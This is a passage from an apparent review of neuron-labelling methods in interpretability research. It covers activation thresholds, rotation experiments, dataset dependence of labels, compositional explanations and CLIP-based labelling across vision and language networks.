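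According to a footnote, the judgement is subjective and the figures are only an indication. Examining five ranges also gives each unit more chances to show unrelated concepts. If each range independently had a 31% chance of showing them, 84% of units would do so in at least one range. Ranges of the same unit are not independent, and relations between ranges count as well as relations within them, so the near match with 85% may be a coincidence. Even so, the increase does not prove that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones.

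The 85% figure also depends on how default labels are treated, and so on which weak activations are given a meaning. If the weakest range has a default label in 93% of units, and a union of colours counts as unrelated to streets, for example, at most about 7% of units could pass as specialised. The reported 15% is higher, which implies some allowance for these labels. The 85% figure is still evidence against calling a unit an exclusive detector just because its strongest activations match one concept.

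*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examines the same question in language models, without image masks. It records the activations a neuron produces for inputs containing a given concept and finds that they form a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The distributions for different concepts overlap little in the neurons most relevant to those concepts and overlap most in the least relevant ones. In one polysemantic neuron, a well-chosen range could partly separate the concepts, but in another the distributions overlap completely, so no range would separate them.

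*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports a less orderly pattern in language models, using earlier measurements of how neurons respond to tokens (words and pieces of words). The groups of related tokens to which a neuron responds overlap across its activation scale rather than occupying separate segments. Segments with higher average activation contain more closely related tokens. This agrees with the ResNet18 results in that a label taken from the strongest activations describes the part of a unit's behaviour that is easiest to name.

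### Does the network use the weaker activations?

A unit's weaker activations would matter less to its label if later layers ignored them. La Rosa and colleagues masked one range of activations at a time and counted how often ResNet18 changed its prediction. Masking the strongest range changed 13.8% of predictions, and masking any one of the weaker ranges 2, 3 and 4 changed between 11.6% and 12.9%. They concluded that the full spectrum of activations affects the network's decisions.

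The result shows that activations below the top 0.5% also matter, but it doesn't show that all activations matter equally, because the ranges differ in size. Masking the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions, as many as masking all of range 2, so each of the strongest activations probably has a larger effect. Masking an equally large random selection of activations would have given a useful comparison.

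The experiment also provides little evidence about the labels. Masking the weakest range, where 93% of units have default labels, still changed 9.7% of predictions. So the network can depend on activations whose best label is no better than one from an untrained network. Later layers add up many small values, and removing those values can change a close decision whether or not they correspond to a concept people have named.

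### Other ways to choose the activation threshold

A fixed percentage treats a unit's response to sky and its response to doorknobs alike, although sky covers far more pixels. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, instead set a separate threshold for every pair of unit and concept. They studied generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which learn to produce realistic images. For unit $u$ and concept $c$, the threshold is

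$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(a_u > t;\ s_c)}{H(a_u > t,\ s_c)}$$

Here $a_u > t$ indicates whether the unit is active at a pixel, and $s_c$ indicates whether a segmentation model marks the concept there. The numerator $I$ is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The denominator $H$ is their joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each completely determines the other.

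For a concept that covers 10% of the pixels, a unit with a high threshold might be active on 0.5% of the pixels, all inside the concept. The ratio is about 0.03 and the IoU is 0.05. At a lower threshold, the same unit might be active on 10% of the pixels, with 60% of those inside the concept. The ratio rises to 0.17 and the IoU to 0.43. The information-based rule would select the lower threshold, and a unit that barely qualified under the fixed percentage would look like an excellent detector.

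This may be one reason why the scores in *GAN Dissection* are high by the standards of Network Dissection. One unit in a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a living-room generator matches sofas with 0.29. The images also differ, since a dining-room generator produces many tables. Comparing these scores with the 0.09 for the airplane unit in VGG-16 would therefore be a poor way to judge which network has the better detectors.

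Adapting the threshold to the concept removes the low ceiling on scores for large concepts, but it also raises the score a unit can get by chance. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.05 and its pixel accuracy exceeded 0.75. If pixel accuracy means the share of pixels on which the unit and the segmentation agree, two unrelated regions that each cover 10% of the image would pass, with an IoU of 0.053 and an accuracy of 0.82. Bau and colleagues chose their thresholds on a separate set of images, which avoids overfitting to the images used for scoring but does not lower the score a large mask can get by chance.

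At the permissive extreme, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) counts a neuron as active at any value above zero. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, which represent another network's activity with a small number of active features. Most of their neurons are at zero for any given input, so few count as active even under this rule. In ResNet18, the same rule would include all the weak activations that attract default labels.

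*GAN Dissection* compares names based on a unit's strongest activations with labels based on a wider sample. The twenty images that most activated one unit in the living-room generator showed mostly sofas, and people called the unit "sofa". Across 1,000 images, the automatic procedure labelled it "ceiling", because many ceilings activated it outside the top twenty. Such reversals were uncommon. People gave consistent descriptions to 201 of the layer's 512 units, and 154 of these also had an automatic label with an IoU above 0.05. The human and automatic labels were identical for 104 of the 154 units, and most of the others differed only in how specific they were. Raters accepted 149 of the 154 automatic labels.

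## Whether the network's own units are special directions

Every objection so far also applies to a weighted mixture of units. A mixture has a top 0.5% of activations, a ceiling on its IoU with each concept, and 1,197 chances to match a concept, just as a unit does. If labels came only from the scoring procedure, mixtures would get as many labels as units. Comparing the two is therefore the best test of whether units are special, and the result is the strongest evidence that the labels are not just a product of the cutoffs.

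Before 2017, the usual view was that units are not special directions. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of high-level units were as interpretable as the units themselves. They looked at the images that most strongly activated a unit and at those that scored highest along a random direction, and the images in each set seemed to share something recognisable. If random combinations are as interpretable as units, rotating a layer's axes should change which concepts appear but not how many. Bau and colleagues tested whether rotation reduces the number, as it would if training favoured the unit axes.

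### Rotating the axes of conv5

Bau and colleagues used the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. At each position in an image, the layer outputs 256 numbers, $f(x)$. They multiplied these by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$:

$$r = Q f(x), \qquad Q^{T}Q = I$$

Each number in $r$ is a weighted sum of all 256 units. Because $Q$ is orthogonal, it turns the axes without changing the distances between activity patterns, and multiplying by $Q^T$ recovers the original values. To avoid favouring any orientation, the researchers filled a 256 × 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and applied the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which converts the matrix into perpendicular directions of length one.

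With two units, one for airplanes ($a$) and one for grass ($g$), a rotation of 45 degrees would give $(a+g)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(g-a)/\sqrt{2}$. The first new unit responds to both airplanes and grass, and the second responds to grass but airplanes suppress it. With 256 units, the squared weights in each mixture add to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size. About half the weights are negative.

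The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations $Q^{\alpha}$, which follow the shortest path from no rotation ($\alpha = 0$) to the full one ($\alpha = 1$). The number of concepts declined as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors, and the Places365 network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

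The rotation destroys no information. If $g$ stands for the rest of the network, then $g'(r) = g(Q^T r)$ gives exactly the same predictions from the rotated layer. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn to use rotated inputs. They froze an AlexNet up to pool5, the pooling step after conv5, and retrained the three layers above it from scratch. Accuracy on Places365 rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without rotation and to 51.7% with it. Interpretable axes therefore made almost no difference to how well the later layers performed.

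The rotated and original layers were tested with the same images, concepts and cutoffs, so a lenient cutoff can't explain why one matched five times as many concepts as the other. Searching for the best of 1,197 concepts can't explain it either, because the search gave both layers the same number of chances to match.

A count of scores above a cutoff can exaggerate a change in the scores. One list on the project page, apparently from a late stage of the same network's training, has 99 conv5 detectors covering 61 concepts. If every score fell by half, between 19 and 25 concepts would remain. The scores would have to fall by about 60% for 80% of the concepts to be lost. These estimates assume that all scores fall by the same proportion and that the labels stay the same, but they suggest that the drop in overlap was also large.

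The result also helps explain what Szegedy and colleagues saw, because a direction can look meaningful in its top few images and match the concept poorly elsewhere. For some concepts, such as heads, Zhou and colleagues found that the images that most activated a mixed direction looked very consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

### Many detectors, few concepts

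The 80% figure refers to distinct concepts, and their number can change much more than the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues publish results for 20 points in the training of their Places205 AlexNet, from iteration 1 to iteration 2,400,818. In one of the lists, apparently from iteration 1,108, detectors make up 166 of the 384 units in conv4. At 256 images per iteration, the network had been trained on about 284,000 images by then, or 12% of one pass through its training set.

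The 166 detectors in this barely trained layer cover only 20 concepts, and five of those concepts account for three quarters of the detectors. The layer would still look highly interpretable if judged by total detectors, because 43% of its units have a label.

| Label | Conv4 detectors |
|---|---|
| Grass | 42 |
| Banded | 37 |
| Sky | 20 |
| Chequered | 14 |
| Sea | 13 |
| 15 other concepts | 40 |

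The positions of these units in the layer suggest that many are near-duplicates. AlexNet splits conv4 into two halves, each of which receives input from only one half of conv3. All 42 grass detectors and all 13 sea detectors are in the first half, and all 20 sky detectors are in the second. Units in the same half probably respond to a few shared patterns of colour and texture, which Network Dissection labels with the closest available concept.

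More than half of the 166 labels are for objects, although Zhou and colleagues found that object detectors begin to appear in conv5 only after about 10,000 iterations. The two layers may develop at different speeds. Grass, sky and sea also have typical colours and positions, so a unit can match them without recognising an object. Some detectors need no training, since units in untrained networks also received the default labels.

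Later in training, the number of concepts grows faster than the number of detectors. Besides the conv5 list with 99 detectors and 61 concepts, the project has another with 88 detectors and 29 concepts. All five grass detectors in the larger list are also grass detectors in the smaller one, so the smaller list probably comes from an earlier stage of the same training. From the smaller list to the larger, the number of detectors increased by an eighth, while the number of concepts more than doubled. Unit 230, for example, changed from "sky" to "skyscraper". Zhou and colleagues describe two similar cases, in which units detected roads before switching to cars and airplanes.

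The rotated conv5 may still have many units above the cutoff, even with 80% fewer concepts. A random rotation mixes the units without favoring any of them, so the few with the largest activations influence almost every mixture. The mixtures could then resemble one another and share a handful of labels. Reporting the total number of detectors after rotation would show whether this happens. Researchers could also rescale all the units to the same variance before rotating, so that none dominates because of its scale.

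Even if the mixtures shared labels, the original axes would still separate concepts that the rotated axes blend. But this would show only that units cover more concepts than the mixtures do, which is a weaker claim than that mixtures match no concept.

### What else a rotation changes

Rotation also changes the shape of the activation distribution. A ReLU unit typically outputs zero for many inputs and a high value for a few. A random mixture of 256 such units has a distribution closer to a bell curve. Its top 0.5% can include places where several unrelated units happen to be active together, and a mask of such places is unlikely to match one concept.

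This effect does not depend on training, so rotation could remove some detectors even in an untrained network. Rotating an untrained AlexNet would measure that part of the loss. The sparse activations of ReLU units are still a real difference between units and mixtures, not a flaw in the experiment, and may be one reason why units are easier to label.

A random rotation is also a weak baseline. The experiment shows that the unit axes match concepts much better than typical alternatives do. Some other rotation may still match concepts better than the units, and other researchers have trained directions for that purpose.

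### Why training might favour the unit axes

The most obvious reason for units to be special is that the network treats them separately. ReLU zeroes negative values one unit at a time, so its result depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU turns two units with values (1, −1) into (1, 0). After the 45-degree rotation above, the same values become (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), so the first unit's positive value is lost.

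A network can filter out weak evidence for airplanes without affecting its evidence for grass if each has its own unit, whereas a cutoff on a unit that mixes the two affects both. Training can therefore favor aligning useful factors with units, but people may not have names for those factors.

Zhou and colleagues found that AlexNet had far fewer detectors when they added batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations over a batch of images, even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. That explanation is incomplete, because batch normalisation also acts on each unit separately. ResNet and DenseNet, the two networks with the most unique detectors, both use it.

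### Do different networks find the same units?

Researchers can also test whether axes are special without concept labels, by comparing units across networks trained from different starting weights. If training favours particular axes, similar units should recur. If the choice of axes is arbitrary, two networks could represent images the same way overall but with rotated axes, and a unit in one would have no close counterpart in the other.

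Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet from three new sets of random weights and found similar numbers of detectors each time, but similar counts could come from different units.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) pairs the units of two networks so that partners respond as similarly as possible to the same inputs, then gradually rotates the axes of one network. Rotation preserves the overall geometry, so any loss of similarity must come from the units no longer lining up. The results favoured what the paper calls the convergent basis hypothesis, that networks trained from different starting weights arrive at similar units.

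Khosla and colleagues extended the comparison to brains. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings. The original axes of vision and hearing networks and of sensory brain regions match across systems better than randomly rotated axes do, and the match is fairly close to the best that any rotation can achieve. This result is important support for the AlexNet experiment because it does not depend on Broden, the activation threshold or the IoU cutoff.

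*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It considers two networks that solve a sufficiently hard task with sufficiently few resources, and proves that if adjacent layers match up to a linear transformation, their individual units must match as well. ReLU gives an idea of why. Suppose the inputs to a ReLU layer are $z$ in one network and $Az$ in the other, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and the outputs also differ only by a matrix $B$:

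$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Az) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

If $z$ can take any value, the right-hand side bends only where a single coordinate of $z$ crosses zero. The left-hand side bends where a coordinate of $Az$ crosses zero. For the bends to coincide, each coordinate of $Az$ must be a positive multiple of one coordinate of $z$. The second network then has the same units as the first, in a different order and at a different scale.

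The theorem's conditions are demanding, and a large network with spare units may not meet them. The theorem also concerns agreement between networks, and two networks could agree on units that match no human concept. De Varda and colleagues also distinguish axes that recur across systems from axes that align with something interpretable. A recurring unit can even be polysemantic, as long as the same mixture of responses recurs.

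### Language models give a weaker result

Gurnee and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur across GPT-2 language models trained from five random starting points. They compared activations over 100 million tokens and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

De Varda and colleagues studied the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each block of a model adds its output, in 12 language models from six families. They used one set of sentences to match each unit in one model with the unit in another model whose activations correlated with it most strongly, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after rotating the axes, and also replaced the second model with brain scans of people reading the same sentences.

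| What the model's units were compared with | Average correlation, original axes | Average correlation, random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses, first set of sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses, second set of sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The advantage of the original axes was small but appeared in all 12 comparisons in each row. It was about the same size when the two models had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting point.

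Comparisons with labelled features gave similar results. De Varda and colleagues used tests of grammar and word endings, category membership, and people's ratings of words for emotion and sensory qualities. The original axes increased the average correlation by 0.018 for syntax and 0.054 for sensory ratings, and the increases for the other features fell in between. Depending on the feature, nine to 12 of the 12 models showed an advantage for the original axes.

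De Varda and colleagues then searched for the best possible rotation, which the AlexNet experiment had not done. The rotation they found did better than the original axes in every model and every kind of comparison, usually by a wide margin, though the gap was smaller for the brain data. A single rotation fitted to 16 feature tasks at once did about as well as rotations fitted to each task separately, so the improvement did not depend on choosing new axes for each feature. They call the original axes "partially canonical", meaning better than arbitrary axes but far from the best.

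The axes also affect how many units it takes to read a feature. De Varda and colleagues trained linear models to predict each feature from all of a layer's units. A few units had a larger share of the weight with the original axes than after random rotations. Some information is therefore concentrated in a few units, even though no single unit captures it as well as the best direction does.

To see how much of the advantage comes from training, they compared pairs of Pythia language models, trained from different random seeds, at 29 points in training. Before training, the original axes increased the average correlation by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant. By the end, the advantage had grown to 0.014, with the largest increase after roughly 30,000 of the 143,000 steps. The AlexNet rotation lacked this untrained baseline. The comparison suggests that training produces most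 of the effect in these language models.

*Contravariance Theory* does not explain this result, because no function like ReLU acts on the individual units of the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the size of each weight's update separately. They also suggest that some residual units may inherit their behaviour from the neurons that feed into them, which do pass through such a function. They propose testing whether the residual units that recur across models get most of their input from neurons that also recur.

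## How the list of concepts and the test images shape the label

The rotation experiments show that units match Broden's concepts better than random mixtures of units do, but a unit might still lose its label if researchers used another list of concepts or other images. The list limits which labels a unit can receive, while researchers see only the unit's responses to the images they test. In Network Dissection, the list depends on the images, because it contains the concepts that people have annotated in them.

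### When the right name is missing

A limited concept list can cause two errors. If a unit responds to something unlisted that rarely overlaps with any listed concept, no score passes the cutoff and the unit looks uninterpretable. If the unlisted thing often overlaps with a listed concept, the unit gets that concept's label.

A wrong label is harder to notice than a missing one, because the unit's label and score both look ordinary. A unit that responded only to shop windows would count as a detector of shop signs if signs covered 0.5% of all pixels and made up one in 13 of the pixels where the unit was active.

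La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, describe a similar case in a scene classifier. Unit 1 seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, but ADE20K's annotated photographs had no label for either. The search returned "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. When they added the missing concepts to the list, the search returned a label that included them, and the IoU rose.

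A longer list makes both errors less likely, but it gives meaningless units more chances to match something and can include concepts the network barely recognises. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained simple classifiers to recognise each Broden concept from the features of a standard image network. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when images that contain the concept rank above those that don't, and adjusted the scores for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers use such concepts to explain. They recommend keeping only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes, though this would leave more units without the right name.

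### One network, two sets of photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet18 trained on Places365, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal, another annotated collection in Broden. In the network's penultimate layer, 123 units had a label above the cutoff with both datasets.

| Unit | Label from ADE20K (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
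|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | Runway (0.071) | Airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues give the number of units with very different labels under ADE20K and Pascal as 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix, so the share is either 49% or 56%. They counted pairs such as "runway" and "airplane" as similar, so near-synonyms do not explain these differences. In their full list, seven units labelled "pool table" with ADE20K have seven different labels with Pascal: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV.

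One reason for such reversals is that the activation threshold is relative. The top 0.5% of a unit's activations on a dataset count as strong, even if the images contain nothing the unit responds to strongly. If Pascal has few of the things that activate unit 239 most, the threshold drops and the label describes weaker responses.

In an extreme case, La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K's photographs of rooms and streets to test a network trained only to classify birds. Among its strongest activations they found matches to "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (0.22), which they call hallucinations. The units may really respond to some colour or shape in pool tables, but the label is of little use for understanding how they help to classify birds.

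Ramaswamy and colleagues reject the possibility that the 69 units are polysemantic, with each dataset revealing a different concept, because only seven of the units score above 0.04 for both of their labels. That test is weaker than it looks, since a concept's frequency affects its IoU. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. If dogs fill a tenth of each image they appear in, a unit has to mark about 5% of the total dog area to pass the threshold in Pascal, and 42% in ADE20K. A unit that responds to both dogs and pool tables could easily miss the threshold for one of them.

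The experiment also changes the images and the list of concepts together, so it cannot show how much each contributes. A better design would label one set of images with both lists, then apply one list to both sets of images.

The problem also affects directions that combine many units. Ramaswamy and colleagues took 32 concepts shared by two datasets and trained a direction for each concept on each dataset. Both directions detected their concept well, but their cosine similarity averaged only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Many directions can separate a concept in one set of photographs, and training on another set may select a different one.

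They advise using probing images that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's final layer on the probing images to reproduce its original predictions. The retrained layer did so for 75.7% of ADE20K images and 63.7% of Pascal images, which makes ADE20K the better choice for this network. They tested Network Dissection on only one network, so other networks may be more or less sensitive.

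### Different sentences, different meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) varied the inputs without using a concept list. They studied BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, with 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces for a marker at the start, and treated each number as a neuron's activation.

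For neuron 221, the Quora sentences with the highest activations asked about the meaning of songs. In one Wikipedia set, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Someone who looked at only one source would have formed a clear but misleading idea of what the neuron represents.

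To see how common this is, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or ten chosen at random. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from but not how they were chosen.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
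|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest score along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random sentences rarely produced the patterns, so people were not just imagining them. But random directions had patterns as often as neurons did. Szegedy and colleagues had reported the same for image networks.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources. That average may rest on few neurons. They report annotating 25 neurons, but their counts for the four sources total 25 sets of sentences, so they apparently did not examine all 25 neurons in every source.

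They trace the illusion mainly to two properties of the data and the model. The four sources occupy regions of BERT's space that are distinct enough for a linear classifier to tell them apart with high accuracy. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences farthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common, even if the direction has no consistent meaning. They also list annotator error as a possible cause.

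Choosing a neuron's top ten sentences has the same weakness as choosing its top 0.5%, because every dataset has a top ten, however weakly its sentences activate the neuron. A careful reader could have noticed this from the raw activations. For a given neuron, the ranges of the top ten activations in two datasets overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more than every top sentence from the other.

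Some meanings did carry over between the two text sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27.0% of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in one of the Wikipedia sets. The trend ran in the same direction in both sources for 5.9% of pairs, about twice the share expected if the trends in the two sources were unrelated.

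*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies, each of which promotes one particular next word, are less exposed to the illusion. Its test text comes from the Pile, a mixture of many smaller collections, and each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of them. This check is useful, but mixing sources is not enough by itself. If a neuron activates most strongly on Quora questions, its top examples in a mixed corpus will all be Quora questions, and any other patterns will stay hidden. Looking at each source separately avoids this.

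### Why resampling is not a substitute

Resampling the probing images from the same dataset is a milder test of a label than switching to a different dataset. Yan and colleagues found Network Dissection's labels fairly stable when they resampled from the same dataset. But new samples of ADE20K contain only ADE20K photographs, so a unit could be labeled "pool table" in every sample and still be labeled "horse" in Pascal.

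Their theory has the same limit, because it assumes that the probing images are a random sample of the population of interest. If so, the winning concept's true score is at most twice the margin of error below the best available score. With the margin of 0.04 worked out earlier, that gap could be as large as 0.08. Many units score less than 0.08 in total, so for them the guarantee cannot rule out that another concept on the list fits much better, though actual errors are usually smaller than this worst case.

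Yan and colleagues report every label that often scores highest across the resamples. This shows when several labels fit about equally well, but the reported labels can come only from the original list.

### Labels made from several concepts

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas extended the list of concepts by joining its entries with AND, OR and AND NOT, and used the resulting logical formulas as labels.

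Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels. Tennis courts cover 800 pixels, of which the unit marks 300, so the IoU for "tennis court" is 300/1,500 = 0.20. Baseball fields cover another 600 pixels, of which it marks 250, and the IoU for "baseball field" is 250/1,350 = 0.19. The formula "tennis court OR baseball field" covers 1,400 pixels and includes 550 of the active ones. Its IoU is

$$\frac{550}{1000 + 1400 - 550} = 0.30$$

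Here the formula describes the unit better than either concept alone. Network Dissection would have labeled the unit a tennis court detector, omitting nearly half of what the method found.

Broden's concepts allow about 15 billion formulas of three concepts, if different orders count separately, and trying them all would take too long. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which scores all single concepts, keeps a few of the best, extends each of these with every other concept and connective, and again keeps only the best. The search stops at a maximum length that the researcher sets in advance, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, and returns the formula with the highest IoU. If it keeps the five best formulas at each step, it scores only about 54,000 formulas per unit.

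A formula can hardly help scoring higher than a single concept. Let $I$ be the current intersection and $U$ the current union, and suppose that adding a concept with OR brings in $a$ active pixels and $e$ inactive ones. Then

$$\frac{I+a}{U+e} > \frac{I}{U} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \frac{a}{e} > \frac{I}{U}$$

Adding a concept with OR raises the IoU whenever $a/e$, the ratio of active to inactive pixels it adds, exceeds the current IoU. If gravel covers 400 other pixels in the example and the unit is active on 100 of them, then $a/e$ is 0.33 and adding "OR gravel" raises the IoU from 0.297 to 0.302. For a unit with an IoU of 0.05, which is about average for ResNet18, more than one active pixel for every 20 inactive ones is enough. AND NOT raises the IoU when it removes an area where the unit is rarely active. With a thousand concepts to try, one almost always helps, and if none does,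 the search can keep the shorter formula.

Mu and Andreas judged 31% of units to be polysemantic because their formulas joined unrelated concepts. Some of those units may respond mainly to one thing, with a second or third concept that adds a few hundredths to the score. The length limit can also hide some of the things a unit responds to, since the formula for a unit that responds to six unrelated things can include only three. Reporting how many of a unit's active pixels each concept accounts for would help distinguish the two cases.

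Beam search can also miss the best formula. The faster search in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* guarantees only the best formula within the beam. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds the best of all formulas of a given length. On Broden, this algorithm gave a different result from beam search for 9% of units in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161.

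In the ResNet18 units where the two searches disagreed, the better formulas raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077, so formulas with different meanings can fit almost equally well. Some fit exactly equally well. For one unit, beam search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the new algorithm found "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first implies that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset contains both, so any score computed on it would be the same for the two formulas.

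### Counting images instead of pixels

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object to judging formulas by the score that the search maximises. One of their units went from an IoU of 0.049 to 0.169 as its label grew to ten concepts, from "bullring" and "volleyball court" to "NOT railing". They propose a second measure:

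$$\mathrm{DetAcc} = \frac{\text{images where the unit is active on the labelled region}}{\text{images that contain the label}}$$

Any overlap counts, so the measure shows how consistently a unit responds to its labeled concept, regardless of how well the response covers the outline.

| Network | Units where the formula has the higher IoU | Units where the formula has the higher detection accuracy | Units where the single concept has the higher detection accuracy |
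|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 99.8% | 43% | 56% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 61% | 38% |
| ResNet50 | 99.95% | 45% | 54% |
| DenseNet161 | 99.95% | 43% | 56% |

The formulas, which had up to three concepts, almost always had a higher IoU than the single concept. But the single concept had higher detection accuracy for more than half the units in three of the four networks.

Detection accuracy has its own bias, towards short labels. Suppose a unit responds in 30 of 40 images with tennis courts and in 36 of 60 with baseball fields, and that no image has both. Its detection accuracy is 0.75 for "tennis court", 0.60 for "baseball field" and 66/100 = 0.66 for "tennis court OR baseball field". When two concepts never share an image, the accuracy for the OR formula is a weighted average of the two separate accuracies, so it cannot exceed the higher one. The measure would therefore favour "tennis court"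 even though the unit responds to both. It also ignores false alarms, so a unit that was active everywhere would get a perfect score.

Makinwa and colleagues offer some evidence that detection accuracy is a useful measure. For each ResNet18 unit, they measured how accurately the network classified images in which the unit was active and its three-concept label was present. Across units, this classification accuracy had a correlation of 0.49 with detection accuracy and 0.12 with IoU. The correlation doesn't show that the units contribute to classification, since large and distinctive objects may be easy both for a unit to detect and for the whole network to classify.

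Using detection accuracy to choose the label from the beam left 438 of 512 units with a single concept and lowered the correlation to 0.36. Detection accuracy worked better as a stopping rule, where the search still ranked formulas by IoU but stopped when detection accuracy no longer improved. This left 245 units with one concept and gave a correlation of 0.53. The stopping rule removes the arbitrary length limit and keeps the label from growing just because a longer one is available.

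### Replacing the annotations with a model

Formulas still depend on the annotated concepts. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) removes the need for annotations by using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The researcher supplies any list of words and any collection of images. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, and the method records the unit's average activation on each image. It then labels the unit with the word whose scores across the images are most similar to the unit's activations.

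Using CLIP instead of annotators makes the list of concepts easy to extend, but the label still depends on that list and on the test images. If CLIP fails to distinguish two concepts, the labels will mix them up too. Averaging over the activation map also discards location, so if airplanes and runways always appear together, the method has little basis for telling an airplane unit from a runway unit.

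*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces MILAN, which writes a description of each unit instead of choosing one from a list. It looks for a phrase that is much more probable given the unit's most active image regions than it would be otherwise. MILAN learns its vocabulary from human descriptions. According to *DeViL* (2023), which trains a similar model on the same data, the dataset has over 50,000 of them, written by people who saw the 15 images that most activated each unit, with everything outside the active regions masked. MILAN can name patterns that are missing from Broden, but it depends on what its annotators noticed and could describe, and its descriptions cover only the extreme top of a unit's activity.

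La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method keeps the formulas and the IoU but uses a segmentation model to mark the concepts. They compared its labels with labels based on human annotations, using the same ADE20K photographs and list of names, so that only the source of the masks differed. In ResNet18's strongest activation range, the two sets of labels shared just 56% of their concepts.

Many of the differences were small, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same unit. Others were mistakes, as when the segmentation model marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. About 19% of the concepts were mismatches between things that rarely or never appeared together. The average IoU was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with the segmentation model's masks. These averages can't be used to judge which labels are right, because each set is scored against its own masks.

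The method is more clearly useful where no suitable annotations exist. For the bird classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin supplied bird species, colours and body parts as concepts and used photographs of birds. They asked 100 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how many of the concepts in a label were relevant to the task. Labels made from the bird concepts averaged 4.30, compared with 1.51 for labels based on ADE20K. The question was about relevance to birds, so labels made of bird terms had an advantage. The averages were much closer, at 3.32 and 3.17, for ratings of how many concepts appeared in the active regions.

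The wording of the list also affects the masks. For each group of concepts, the segmentation model gives every pixel the most likely name in the group, even if none fits well. Adding "shop window" can therefore take pixels away from "window" and change the scores of units unrelated to shops. La Rosa and Gilpin encourage researchers to look at a unit's activations, add the concepts that seem to be missing and run the search again. The search will reject a concept that overlaps poorly with the activations, but one chosen to fit the images the researcher looked at is likely to score well on them, so the new label needs testing on images the researcher has not seen.

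## Whether a label predicts the unit's whole behaviour

Even the best label from a good list of concepts may describe only a unit's strongest responses. If "airplane" described everything a unit did, airplanes would reliably activate it and nothing else would. Researchers can check this by counting a unit's misses and false alarms over a whole dataset.

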